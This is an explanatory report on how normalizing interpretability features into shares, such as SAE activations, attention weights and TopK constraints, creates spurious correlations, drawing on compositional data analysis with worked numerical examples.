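# Spurious correlations when interpretability features are normalized proportions

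## Features, shares and co-activation

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this research studies features, which are quantities that a researcher reads from a model's internals and takes to represent concepts such as French text, a legal citation or an apology. Researchers often then ask which features rise together, which exclude each other and which form groups. As evidence, they usually use correlations or counts of how often features are active together.

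Such statistics behave differently when the features are proportions of a fixed total. If one proportion rises, the others must fall by the same combined amount, so some correlation appears whatever the model is doing. Statisticians have known about this problem since the 1890s, and they developed compositional data analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with proportions, largely in response. In language models, researchers have measured the effect directly mainly in attention weights. For features extracted with sparse autoencoders, much of the argument is derived mathematically rather than measured.

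### Features and sparse autoencoders

At each of its layers, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long vector of numbers. The individual entries of this vector are hard to interpret, because a single entry tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder turns the model's vector x into a list of feature activations a, and its decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

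a = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Da + c

Training sets the matrices W and D and the constants b and c. The function σ typically turns negative values into zero. Training mainly minimizes the squared difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, but it also keeps most entries of a at zero. It can do this by penalizing the sum of the activations or by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, explain that most entries should be zero because a single sentence contains very few concepts, even though a whole dataset may span a great many. The dictionary can therefore be very large. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features, trained on a middle-to-late layer of Llama 3.3 70B.

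A feature is a number, while a concept is a characteristic that a text has or lacks. Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable when its values track a single concept, so a feature's label is a hypothesis about which concept it tracks. To produce a label, Jiang and colleagues showed a language model ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and asked what the first ten had in common.

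The decoder is linear, so each activation has a definite meaning. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, write the reconstruction as a sum, x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + c, where each d is one feature's direction in the model's vector space and c is a constant. The value a₁ is the amount of direction d₁ in the sum. This is the feature's raw activation, its value before it is divided by a total. Its size matters in its own right, because doubling every raw activation doubles the length of the reconstruction, apart from c.

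### Raw activations and shares

A share is a feature's value divided by the total over a set of features, so that the shares of the set sum to one. The division itself goes by the name of closure. Here it is for three features on three tokens:

| Token | Raw activations | Total | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 5 | 10 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| B | 4, 6, 10 | 20 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| C | 2, 3, 15 | 20 | 0.10, 0.15, 0.75 |

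From token A to token B, every feature's activation doubles and no share changes. From A to C, the first two features' activations stay the same, but their shares halve because the third feature's activation grows. Shares also depend on which features the analyst includes in the sum. Without the third feature, the first two have shares of 0.4 and 0.6 on all three tokens. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) lists this dependence on the choice of components and spurious correlation among the problems that the unit sum creates.

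A composition is a vector of non-negative parts that carries only relative information. *The Information-Geometric Perspective of Compositional Data Analysis* (2020) calls its absolute size "irrelevant" and locates all the information in the ratios between parts. People usually write compositions as shares that sum to 1, but the definition in *Log-Ratio Propagation on the Simplex* (2026) allows any positive constant sum, such as a million for parts per million. Lovell, Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues (2015), in *Proportionality*, a paper on gene expression, do not require a constant sum. They treat (2, 3, 4) and (20, 30, 40) as the same composition if only their ratios are informative. By that standard tokens A and B are identical, but whether an analyst should treat them as identical depends on the subject matter.

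The simplex is the set of all vectors of non-negative shares that sum to one. With three features, it is a triangle. Each corner represents a token on which one feature has a share of one, and the centre represents a token on which all three shares are equal. Any two shares determine the third, so a point in the triangle has only two free coordinates. Many formal definitions require every share to be strictly positive, because the standard methods take logarithms. SAE features don't meet this requirement because they are zero on most tokens.

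In real data, shares can change very differently from amounts. Lovell and colleagues examined 3,031 messenger RNAs (the molecules that carry a gene's instructions) in yeast cells deprived of a nutrient. The total amount of RNA changed a great deal during the experiment. Over the first three hours, 1,399 of these messenger RNAs decreased in absolute amount while their shares increased.

### Measuring whether two features go together

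The most familiar statistic is the Pearson correlation, which is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two quantities follow a straight line. An analyst can compute it on raw activations or on shares.

Many SAE studies first reduce each activation to on or off. A feature fires when its activation exceeds a threshold, and two features co-activate when both fire on the same token or in the same document. Studies use different thresholds and units of text. Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing above an activation of 1, and two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. Jiang and colleagues took each feature's highest activation in a document. When co-activation is counted by document, two features can co-activate in every document without ever firing on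 the same token.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 tokens, feature A fires on 200, feature B on 100, and both on 40:

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| A silent | 60 | 740 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two features fire together on 40 of the 1,000 tokens. If they were independent, they would fire together on 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the tokens, or 20. Lift is the joint rate divided by the product of the separate rates, here 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), here 0.69 using the natural logarithm. Independent features have a lift of 1 and a PMI of 0.

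The phi coefficient is simply the Pearson correlation of the two on/off indicators, coded as 1 and 0. In terms of the four cells it is

φ = (40 × 740 − 160 × 60) / √(200 × 800 × 100 × 900) = 0.17.

Calculating the correlation from the covariance gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02 and the standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so the correlation is 0.02 / 0.12 ≈ 0.17. One analyst can therefore correctly report that the features fire together twice as often as expected by chance, and another that they correlate only weakly.

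Li and colleagues compared phi with four other measures when they grouped features by co-activation. For the table above, those four measures range from 0.15 for Jaccard similarity (the joint count over the number of tokens on which either feature fires) to 0.78 for simple matching (the fraction of tokens on which the two agree). Independent features with these firing rates would score 0.74 on simple matching, nearly all of it from tokens on which neither fires. In their data, the groups formed using phi best matched the features' directions in the model's vector space. Jiang and colleagues used normalized PMI, which is PMI divided by the negative logarithm of the joint rate. Its value for the table is 0.22. In one of their tests, they picked out pairs that scored above 0.6 but whose labels had little to do with each other.

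The range of phi depends on how often the features fire, which matters for sparse features. At the firing rates of A and B, the lowest possible phi is −0.17, reached when they never fire together. For two features that each fire on 1% of tokens, the minimum is about −0.01, so a phi that looks negligible may mean that the features never fire together. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) uses the average absolute phi as a main measure and notes that a change in firing rates does not by itself change phi. That is true for independent features, whose phi is zero whatever their firing rates, but the minimum and maximum possible values of phi do change with firing rates.

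On/off counts are not shares, and if a feature counts as firing whenever its activation is above zero, dividing activations by a positive total does not change the counts. Zeros stay at zero and positive values stay positive. A fixed total can still affect the analysis in other ways. With a threshold above zero, the counts can depend on whether the threshold is applied before or after the division. The second feature in the earlier example has the same raw activation on tokens A and C, but a cut-off at a share of 0.2 would count it as firing only on A. A rule that fixes how many features may fire on each token constrains the on/off values directly. An analyst can also turn the finished counts into shares. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does this to measure how widely a feature's co-activation spreads over other features. For a given feature,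 it computes the rate at which each other feature fires alongside it, then divides those rates by their sum. If two partners have rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the first has a share of 0.75. If the second partner's rate rises to 0.3, the first partner's share drops to 0.5, although its own rate has not changed.

### What "spurious" means

In this report, a spurious correlation is a correlation among shares that is absent among the raw activations the analyst wants to know about. Suppose two features have raw activations of (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4) on four tokens. Their Pearson correlation is zero. Dividing each pair by its total gives the first feature shares of 0.50, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.50, and the second feature gets the remainder. The correlation is now −1, because two shares that sum to one can only move in opposite directions. This correctly describes how the two features split their total,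 but it is no evidence that one feature suppresses the other.

Whether a correlation is spurious thus depends on the target, a point that goes back to the early literature. Karl Pearson introduced the term "spurious correlation" in 1897 for correlations between ratios, and Yule (1927) qualified it in *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*. If someone groups measurements of three human bones in threes at random, the ratio of the first to the third will still correlate with the ratio of the second to the third, at about 0.5 by the book's approximation. The ratios are not necessarily misleading, however. If the ratios were the unrelated quantities, multiplying them by the third measurement would create a correlation among the absolute measurements instead. For Yule, which of the two misleads depends on which quantities the causes under investigation directly determine.

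For an SAE, this test usually favours raw activations, because the decoder multiplies the feature directions by raw activations rather than shares. The question of which concept dominates a token, however, is about shares. An analyst cannot infer from shares alone how raw activations correlate. Lovell and colleagues illustrate this with seven pairs of shares that are equally compatible with absolute amounts correlating at −1, 0 or +1.

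The term "spurious correlation" has other meanings in other fields. In most sciences, according to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), it means a non-causal correlation. The paper's example is the link between the tide and the brightness of the night, which the phase of the moon explains. In machine learning, the term often refers to a link between a class label and an incidental attribute of the data. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) traces these links to coincidence or to confounding by an outside variable.

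Confounding is common among features. Jiang and colleagues found that features for questions and answers co-occur with features for software in the Pile, a large text collection, and traced the link to discussions in the style of the website StackExchange, which contain both. These features fire in the same documents, so their correlation does not depend on dividing by a total. Other correlations arise by chance. The 20,480 features in Levinson's main experiment form about 209 million pairs, and some of them will look related by luck in a finite sample. Checking new text reveals which correlations were due to chance, but a correlation created by closure will recur in every new sample, however large.

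When two quantities share a component, zero may be the wrong value to compare their correlation with. Tu (2016), in *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*, gives a medical example. Among 47 gum lesions, depth before surgery correlated at 0.35 with the percentage reduction in depth afterwards. Tested against zero, this suggests that deeper lesions improved proportionally more. But depth before surgery enters both quantities, and Tu calculates that a treatment that worked equally well at every depth would have produced a correlation of 0.63. The observed correlation is significantly lower than that, which leads to the opposite conclusion, that deeper lesions improved proportionally less.

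The question for the rest of this report is whether analysts of neural networks can make the same mistake and take arithmetic for a relation between features. It arises in Levinson's experiment, where a modified training method lowered the average absolute phi by 7.5%, from a baseline of about 0.0023. Training held both the modified SAE and the ordinary one to an average of 64 active features per token, so that limit is unlikely to explain the difference between them. The baseline is harder to interpret, because some of it may reflect concepts that belong together or apart, and some may come from the limit itself. Separating the two requires a null model, a calculation of what phi would be if the features were unrelated but the limit still held.

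## How dividing by a total creates correlation

A null model for shares has to include two effects that change correlations in opposite directions. Dividing two features by the same total makes their shares rise and fall together. But the total includes the features, so a rise in one lowers the shares of all the others. Karl Pearson described the effect of a common divisor in 1897, and geologists began studying the effect of a fixed total around 1960.

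### Pearson's common divisor

Take three unrelated quantities x, y and z, and divide the first two by z. The ratios x/z and y/z correlate positively, because an unusually large z makes both ratios small and an unusually small z makes both large. Yule derives Pearson's approximation for the size of this correlation:

ρ ≈ v_z² / √((v_x² + v_z²)(v_y² + v_z²))

Each v is a coefficient of variation, the ratio of a quantity's standard deviation to its mean. The approximation assumes that the quantities vary little relative to their means. If all three coefficients are equal, ρ is 0.5, which is where the figure for the randomly grouped bones came from. ρ rises to 0.9 if the divisor's coefficient is three times that of x and y, falls to 0.1 if it is a third of theirs, and is 0 if the divisor is constant.

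In Pearson's case the divisor is a separate quantity, but when an analyst computes shares, the divisor includes the numerators. This troubled geologists, who usually report a rock's composition in percentages. In *Compositional Data Analysis*, a retrospective on the field, Aitchison names Felix Chayes as the main critic of correlations between such percentages. Chayes objected that a negative bias distorts these correlations. Geologists came to call this the closure problem. According to Aitchison, researchers largely ignored these warnings, and the critics kept describing the distortion instead of looking for a better method.

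### The closure identity

The negative bias follows from an identity that takes one line to prove. Aitchison (1984), in *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions*, gives the proof. Let x₁, x₂, …, x_D be the shares of D features. On every token they sum to 1, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so

cov(xᵢ, x₁ + x₂ + … + x_D) = 0.

The left side contains the covariance of xᵢ with itself, which is its variance. Moving that term to the right gives

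Σ cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −var(xᵢ), where the sum runs over every j other than i.

Any share that varies must therefore have a negative covariance with at least one other share. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, the text or the distribution of the features. It applies whenever a sum is fixed, as the number of active features is under a TopK rule, which a later section covers.

Correlations are easier to interpret than covariances. Write sᵢ for the standard deviation of share i and rᵢⱼ for the correlation between shares i and j, so that their covariance is rᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ. Substituting this into the identity and dividing by sᵢ leaves Σ rᵢⱼsⱼ = −sᵢ. Dividing again, by the sum of the other standard deviations, gives

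(Σ rᵢⱼsⱼ) / (Σ sⱼ) = −sᵢ / (Σ sⱼ), with all sums over j other than i.

The left side is now the average correlation of feature i with the others, giving more weight to more variable features. The right side depends only on the standard deviations.

If all D shares are equally variable, the average correlation between them is −1/(D−1), which is −1 for two features, −0.5 for three, −0.11 for ten and −0.016 for 64. If some shares vary more than others, the number of features can be a poor guide to the size of the correlations, which also depends on how concentrated the variation is. For example, if one of 64 shares has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the other 63 have standard deviations of 0.01, the average correlation between the variable share and the rest is −0.2/0.63, or about −0.32, twenty times as large as in the equal case.

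The same numbers also produce positive correlations. The 63 less variable shares add up to one minus the variable share, so their sum has the same variance as that share, 0.04. Their individual variances add up to only 63 × 0.0001 = 0.0063, so the covariances among them must account for the remaining 0.0337, which means an average correlation of about +0.09. In general, whenever one share's variance exceeds the sum of the others' variances, the covariances among those others have a positive sum.

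With only three features, the variances determine the correlations completely. Since x₃ = 1 − x₁ − x₂, the variance of x₃ is s₁² + s₂² + 2r₁₂s₁s₂, and therefore

r₁₂ = (s₃² − s₁² − s₂²) / (2s₁s₂).

With three shares, the variances determine the correlations, so reporting the correlations as well adds no information. In larger sets, the variances alone no longer determine them. For example, 64 features form 2,016 pairs, but the identity gives only 64 equations to restrict their correlations.

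The identity also holds for features that really exclude one another, so a negative correlation may be genuine. To find out how much of the correlation is spurious, an analyst has to start from raw activations whose relation is known.

### A worked example

Let features a and b each have a raw activation of 4 or 6, and let a third feature, S, have a raw activation of 10 or 90. The three are independent and each value is equally likely, so the eight possible combinations are equally common:

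| a | b | S | Total | Share of a | Share of b | Share of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.455 |
| 4 | 4 | 90 | 98 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 6 | 90 | 100 | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.900 |
| 6 | 4 | 90 | 100 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.900 |
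| 6 | 6 | 90 | 102 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.882 |

The correlation between a and b depends on what the analyst does with S:

| Quantities compared | Correlation of a and b |
|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0 |
| Shares of all three features | +0.88 |
| The same shares, only where S is 10 | −0.59 |
| The same shares, only where S is 90 | −0.10 |
| Shares of a and b alone, without S | −1 |

The correlation of +0.88 comes almost entirely from S. When S rises from 10 to 90, the average share of a falls from 0.249 to 0.050, and the average share of b falls with it. This contributes +0.0099 to the covariance of the two shares. Within each half of the table, where S is constant, increasing a or b lowers the other's share, but this contributes only −0.0005. The covariance is therefore 0.0094, and since each share has a variance of 0.0107, the correlation is 0.88. Dividing a and b by S instead of by the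 total would give nearly the same correlation, +0.91, because S makes up most of the total, so the example is close to Pearson's case.

Holding S at 10 removes the variation that moves both shares together. An increase in a or b still lowers the other's share, so the correlation is −0.59. This effect is weaker when S is held at 90, because a and b together make up only about a tenth of the total and a change in either hardly affects it. Removing S and renormalizing leaves only two shares, which must sum to 1, so their correlation is −1.

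The shares of a and S correlate at −0.97, although their raw activations are unrelated. An analyst who looked only at shares could conclude that S suppresses both a and b, and that a and b tend to activate together. A colleague who left S out of the total would conclude that a and b exclude each other. The ratio of a to b is the same whether or not S is included, and the log-ratio methods discussed later build on this fact.

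Real data can show the same reversal. *Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) examines 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland, each expressed as shares of 52 chemical elements. The shares of lanthanum and yttrium, two rare earth elements, correlated at +0.479. When the shares were recalculated using only the nine rare earths, so that those nine summed to one, the same two elements correlated at −0.344 in the same samples. Neither figure is the correlation of the raw amounts, which would not be a useful standard here because the raw total mostly reflects how much material the laboratory processed.

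### When the correlation is positive and when it is negative

S is both the largest feature in the example and the one that varies most relative to its mean. An approximation separates these two properties. For small fluctuations, the percentage change in a share is roughly the percentage change in the feature minus the percentage change in the total. If the raw features are independent, the covariance between the percentage changes of shares i and j is then approximately

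V² − mᵢvᵢ² − mⱼvⱼ².

Here V is the coefficient of variation of the total, vᵢ is that of raw feature i, and mᵢ is the fraction of the average total that feature i supplies. V² is Pearson's effect, the common movement from a shared divisor. The two subtracted terms arise because features i and j are part of that divisor. These terms nearly vanish when both features are tiny, which leaves a positive correlation, but the correlation is negative when the two features supply much of the total's variation.

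In the example with S held at 10, V² is 0.005 and each subtracted term is 0.01, so the covariance is −0.015. Each share's percentage change has a variance of about 0.025, which gives a correlation of −0.60, close to the exact −0.59. When S varies between 10 and 90, V² is about 0.445 and the subtracted terms are about 0.003 each, so the approximation gives a positive covariance. The sign is right, but the fluctuations are too large for the approximation to give an accurate size.

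The most common textbook model for shares never produces a positive correlation. Suppose that the raw features are independent gamma variables, a family of positive, right-skewed quantities, with a common scale and with shape parameters α₁, …, α_D. Their shares follow what statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution. Writing α₀ for the sum of the parameters, the correlation between two shares is

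rᵢⱼ = −√( αᵢαⱼ / ((α₀ − αᵢ)(α₀ − αⱼ)) ).

With parameters (8, 1, 1), the first feature has an average share of 0.8. Its share has a correlation of −√(8/18) = −0.67 with each of the other two shares, which have a correlation of −√(1/81) = −0.11 with each other. All of these correlations are spurious because the raw features are independent.

Here one feature dominates, as S did, but the other two correlate negatively. The difference is in how much each feature varies relative to its mean. A gamma variable with shape α has a coefficient of variation of 1/√α, so the standard deviation is 35% of the mean for the large feature in this model and 100% for the small ones. For S it is 80%, and for a and b it is 20%. In the gamma model, V² and both of the subtracted terms always equal 1/α₀, so the approximate covariance is always −1/α₀. A dominant feature makes the remaining features correlate positively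 only if it varies enough to change the total substantially.

This makes the Dirichlet distribution a risky null model. An analyst who used it would expect closure to produce only negative correlations, and would read any positive one, such as the +0.88 in the worked example, as evidence of a real relation. Aitchison rejects the Dirichlet because it cannot describe the clearly positive correlations in some real compositions.

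No other formula based on shares alone can take its place, because independent raw quantities do not produce a single pattern of correlations after closure. In 1966, Chayes and the statistician William Kruskal proposed a test for whether a set of shares could have come from independent raw quantities. Kork (1977), in *Examination of the Chayes-Kruskal procedure for testing correlations between proportions*, analysed the equations behind the test and concluded that estimating the raw correlations, or even identifying which of them differ from zero, is essentially impossible, even with many variables and a large sample. Aitchison illustrates the problem with a garden planter whose contents go overnight from 3/6 water, 2/6 soil and 1/6 seed to 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. The new shares would be the same whether rain had doubled the water or wind had removed half of the soil and half of the seed.

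Interpretability researchers are usually better placed than geologists because they can record the raw activations and correlate them directly. If they are studying shares, they can shuffle each feature's raw activations separately across tokens to break any relation between features. They can then divide by the new totals to see what correlations the division creates by itself.

### A dominant part in bacterial data

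In *Inferring Correlation Networks from Genomic Survey Data*, Friedman and Alm (2012) tried a version of this shuffling on data from bacterial communities at 18 sites on the human body. Sequencing these communities reveals only the share of each type of bacterium. They linked every pair of types whose shares had a correlation above 0.3 in absolute value. At several sites, one type had negative links to many others, which could suggest that it suppresses them. Friedman and Alm then shuffled the data so that all types were independent, and the same pattern appeared.

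The network of correlations among vaginal bacteria has been traced to a single type of *Lactobacillus* that dominates the samples. When its share changes, all the other shares move together in the opposite direction, so they correlate negatively with *Lactobacillus* and positively with one another. In simulations with known raw correlations, a sufficiently dominant type hid a true negative correlation, and an even more dominant one made it look positive. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme values, had the same problem.

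Across the body sites, Friedman and Alm estimate that ordinary correlations produced three spurious links for every true one and missed 60% of the true links. These figures are less certain than the simulation results. The raw correlations between the bacteria are unknown, so Friedman and Alm treated the output of their own log-ratio method as the truth.

The study also found that shuffled data can contain fewer spurious correlations than the real data. Types that really do rise and fall together swing the total more than they would if they varied independently, and shuffling removes this effect. The study therefore warns against subtracting the shuffled network from the observed one and treating the remainder as real. The same caution applies to groups of SAE features that fire together.

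### Whether large dictionaries make the effect vanish

This effect may be negligible in SAEs, which have tens of thousands of features, while these examples have few parts. For 20,480 equally variable shares, the average correlation between pairs, −1/(D−1), is about −0.00005, which is too small to matter for most purposes. Greenacre and colleagues similarly note that examples of the problem nearly always have very few parts, and that the changes caused by dropping parts and renormalizing can become unimportant when there are very many.

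Friedman and Alm found that the errors in ordinary correlations depend on the effective number of parts, which is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. It equals D when all D shares are equal and falls to 1 when one part makes up the whole total. In their simulations the errors were much smaller at 50 effective parts, the highest number they plotted. They expect ordinary correlations to work well for gene expression, where the effective number is typically in the hundreds or thousands.

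The objection is correct if many features contribute to the variation, the features vary largely independently, and the analyst divides by the total over the whole dictionary. The total is then nearly constant from token to token, so dividing by it changes little.

The effective number can be small even when there are many parts. An attention head in a language model distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can read, and much of it often goes to one token, known as the attention sink. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) reports that the sink receives 0.84 of the weight on average in the small model Llama-3.2-1B. With 0.84 on one token and the rest spread evenly over 999 others, the effective number is only 4.7, and a less even spread would lower it further. However, the effective number measures the size of the parts, whereas the closure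 identity depends on how much they vary. If the sink received exactly 0.84 every time, the other weights would always sum to 0.16, and the sink would create no positive correlations among them. Computing sᵢ/Σsⱼ directly is safer and requires only the shares.

When features tend to rise and fall together, adding more of them also eventually stops reducing the spurious correlation. If D features have equal means, equal coefficients of variation v and an average raw correlation of 0.05, the squared coefficient of variation of their total approaches 0.05v² rather than zero as D grows. By Pearson's formula, two small features with the same v that are unrelated to each other and to the rest then have shares that correlate at about 0.05/1.05, or 0.05. This is roughly a thousand times the size of the −0.00005 above. If the average raw correlation is 0.5, the spurious correlation is 0.33. The yeast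 experiment described earlier shows that the total can vary greatly even in a composition with thousands of parts.

Sparsity weakens the effect when the analyst counts every token. Consider two features that each fire on 1% of tokens, independently of each other and of the total. Suppose that their activations when they fire and the reciprocal of the total all have a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Across all tokens, the features' shares correlate at only about 0.002, because nearly all of the variation is between firing and not firing. On tokens where both fire, the correlation is 0.44. Discarding the zeros to study how strongly two features fire together therefore restores most of Pearson's effect. These figures are calculated from the stated assumptions, not measured on a trained SAE.

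The size of the dictionary doesn't matter if the analyst selects a few features and divides them by their own total. Ten equally variable features chosen from a dictionary of 65,536 then have an average correlation of −0.11, the same as ten features from a dictionary of ten. The correlation between a particular pair can also change substantially even when overall agreement is good. Greenacre and colleagues compared the distances between nine rare earths before and after renormalizing them, using a standard distance for proportions. The two sets of positions matched with a correlation of 0.972, even though the nine included lanthanum and yttrium, whose correlation changed sign.

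## Which interpretability measurements are normalized, and by whom

The closure identity holds wherever a total stays constant, but many interpretability measurements have no constant total. SAE activations usually have one only after an analyst divides them by their sum. Attention weights always have one, and some SAEs hold a different quantity constant, such as the number of active features. The exact constraint determines which correlations are inevitable. Whether those correlations also describe the model depends on whether the constraint comes from the model, the tool that extracts the features, or the analyst.

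### Values that sum to one

In each attention head, a language model computes a score z for every token the head can read. It then turns the scores into weights with a rule called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax applies closure to the exponentials of the scores, so the weights are positive and sum to one. Models also use softmax at their output to turn the score for each token in the vocabulary into the probability that that token comes next.

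Mixture-of-experts models usually have a third set of such weights. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In many designs the weights of the chosen experts sum to one, so they form a subcomposition whose members change from token to token. Other designs score each expert separately and do not fix the total of the weights, so an analyst has to check the particular model.

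Most SAEs do not make their activations sum to one, but two recent designs do. Both use sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo (2016) proposed as an alternative to softmax in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*. Sparsemax returns the point on the simplex closest to the scores and, unlike softmax, can give a weight of exactly zero.

To find this point, sparsemax subtracts the same threshold from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the results sum to one. For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, if only the largest had a nonzero weight, the threshold would be 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The score of 0.9 is above that, so it must have a nonzero weight too. With two nonzero weights, the threshold is (1.2 + 0.9 − 1)/2 = 0.55. The remaining score of 0.1 is below that, so the weights are 0.65, 0.35 and 0.

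The table compares the two rules before and after an increase in the first score:

| Scores | Softmax weights | Sparsemax weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.48, 0.36, 0.16 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| 1.4, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.53, 0.32, 0.15 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 |

The second score stays at 0.9, but its weight falls under both rules. Martins and Astudillo give the rates. Under softmax, a small increase in score i lowers weight j at a rate of pᵢpⱼ, so all the other weights shrink by the same percentage and their ratios do not change. Under sparsemax, a small increase in a score with nonzero weight lowers every other nonzero weight by the same amount, which changes their ratios. For example, scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 all get nonzero weights, and the second weight is 2.2 times the third. If the first score rises to 0.9, the second weight becomes 4 times the third. So a third feature can change the log-ratio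 of two sparsemax features, which cannot happen under softmax.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduces SpaDE, an SAE that uses sparsemax. Each feature has a prototype, a learned point in the model's vector space. SpaDE measures the squared distance from the model's vector to each prototype, multiplies the distances by a negative constant and applies sparsemax, so the features with the nearest prototypes receive the largest activations. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an SAE that works like an attention head. It compares the model's vector with every dictionary entry and applies sparsemax to the scores. On ImageNet images, it activated an average of 24 of its 49,152 features.

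In both designs, the raw activation is already a share, so an analyst has no unnormalized activation to go back to. The closest substitute is the score before sparsemax. In the design by Wang and colleagues, doubling the length of the model's vector doubles every score and makes the weights more concentrated. For example, doubling the scores 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1 changes the weights from 0.65, 0.35 and 0 to 0.80, 0.20 and 0.

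### A fixed number of active features

A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues applied this rule to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), with a dictionary of 16 million features. Their code also sets negative values to zero, so fewer than k features could be active, but they report that the k largest values are almost always positive. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, removes negative values before applying TopK. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, lists commonly reported values of k from 32 to 150.

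TopK puts no limit on the sum of the activations. With k = 2, one token can have activations of 3 and 1 and another can have 30 and 10. The on/off values do add up to a constant, k, so the closure identity applies to them. TopK can also make one feature's activation depend on another's. Suppose three features have values of 5, 4 and 3 before TopK, still with k = 2. TopK keeps 5 and 4. If the third value rises to 4.5, TopK keeps 5 and 4.5, and the second feature's activation drops from 4 to 0 even though its value before TopK did not change. The next section covers the size of this effect in realistic dictionaries.

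BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*) relaxes the limit by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens. With batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, it keeps 131,072 activations, but the number per token can vary. Some tokens had a single active feature and others more than 80. *Priors in Time* (2025) shows mathematically that TopK in effect sets a separate penalty on activity for each token, while BatchTopK sets one for the whole batch. The closure identity still applies to the batch, but it now links the number of active features on one token to the numbers on all the others. If these counts have equal variance, their average correlation is only −1/4,095.

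Even this weak constraint disappears after training, when Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a single threshold. They estimate it by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches. A feature is active if its value exceeds the threshold, regardless of the other features' values. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows the same procedure. Co-activation counts made with such an SAE after training are therefore not constrained by a fixed total, although the features were learned under one.

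### A fixed length, or no constraint

Many language models rescale their internal vector before a layer reads it. A common rule is RMSNorm, which divides each entry by the root mean square of all d entries:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

After the model rescales a vector, and before it multiplies each entry by a learned constant, the squares of the vector's d entries sum to d. Dividing the squares by d gives a composition. The entries are not a composition, because they can be negative and their sum can vary. If the rescaled vectors point equally often in every direction, any two entries have a correlation of zero, while their squares have a correlation of −1/(d−1). Correlations between entries therefore need a different null model from correlations between their squares.

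The two remaining rules treat each feature separately and impose no constraint across features. A ReLU SAE replaces negative values with zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which gives each feature its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets the others to zero. Training penalizes the sum of the activations in the usual ReLU design and the number of active features in JumpReLU. These penalties lower average activity but do not fix the total on any token.

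| Measurement | What stays constant | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Sum over the tokens a head can read | Model |
| Output probabilities | Sum over the vocabulary | Model |
| Routing weights | Usually the sum over experts, or over the chosen experts | Model |
| Vector after RMSNorm | Sum of the squared entries | Model |
| SpaDE and the SAE by Wang and colleagues | Sum of the activations | Feature extractor |
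| TopK SAE | Number of active features on each token | Feature extractor |
| BatchTopK SAE during training | Average number of active features in a batch | Feature extractor |
| BatchTopK SAE after training | Nothing | Nobody |
| ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs | Nothing | Nobody |
| Any activations divided by their total | Sum over the chosen features | Analyst |

All of these SAE types are widely used except the two sparsemax designs. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU and TopK are the most common choices for models with 1 to 10 billion parameters. For larger models, the main public collections are Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2. Both use JumpReLU, so a negative correlation between their raw activations cannot come from a fixed total inside the SAE. Researchers still train new TopK SAEs, as *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) did to study how language models reason.

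### When the model imposes the constraint

An attention head's weights determine how much information it copies from each token. If one token's weight falls because another token's score has risen, the head copies less from the first token, so a negative correlation between attention weights reflects a real effect in the model. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) describes attention as a "zero-sum resource" and the fixed sum as a conservation law.

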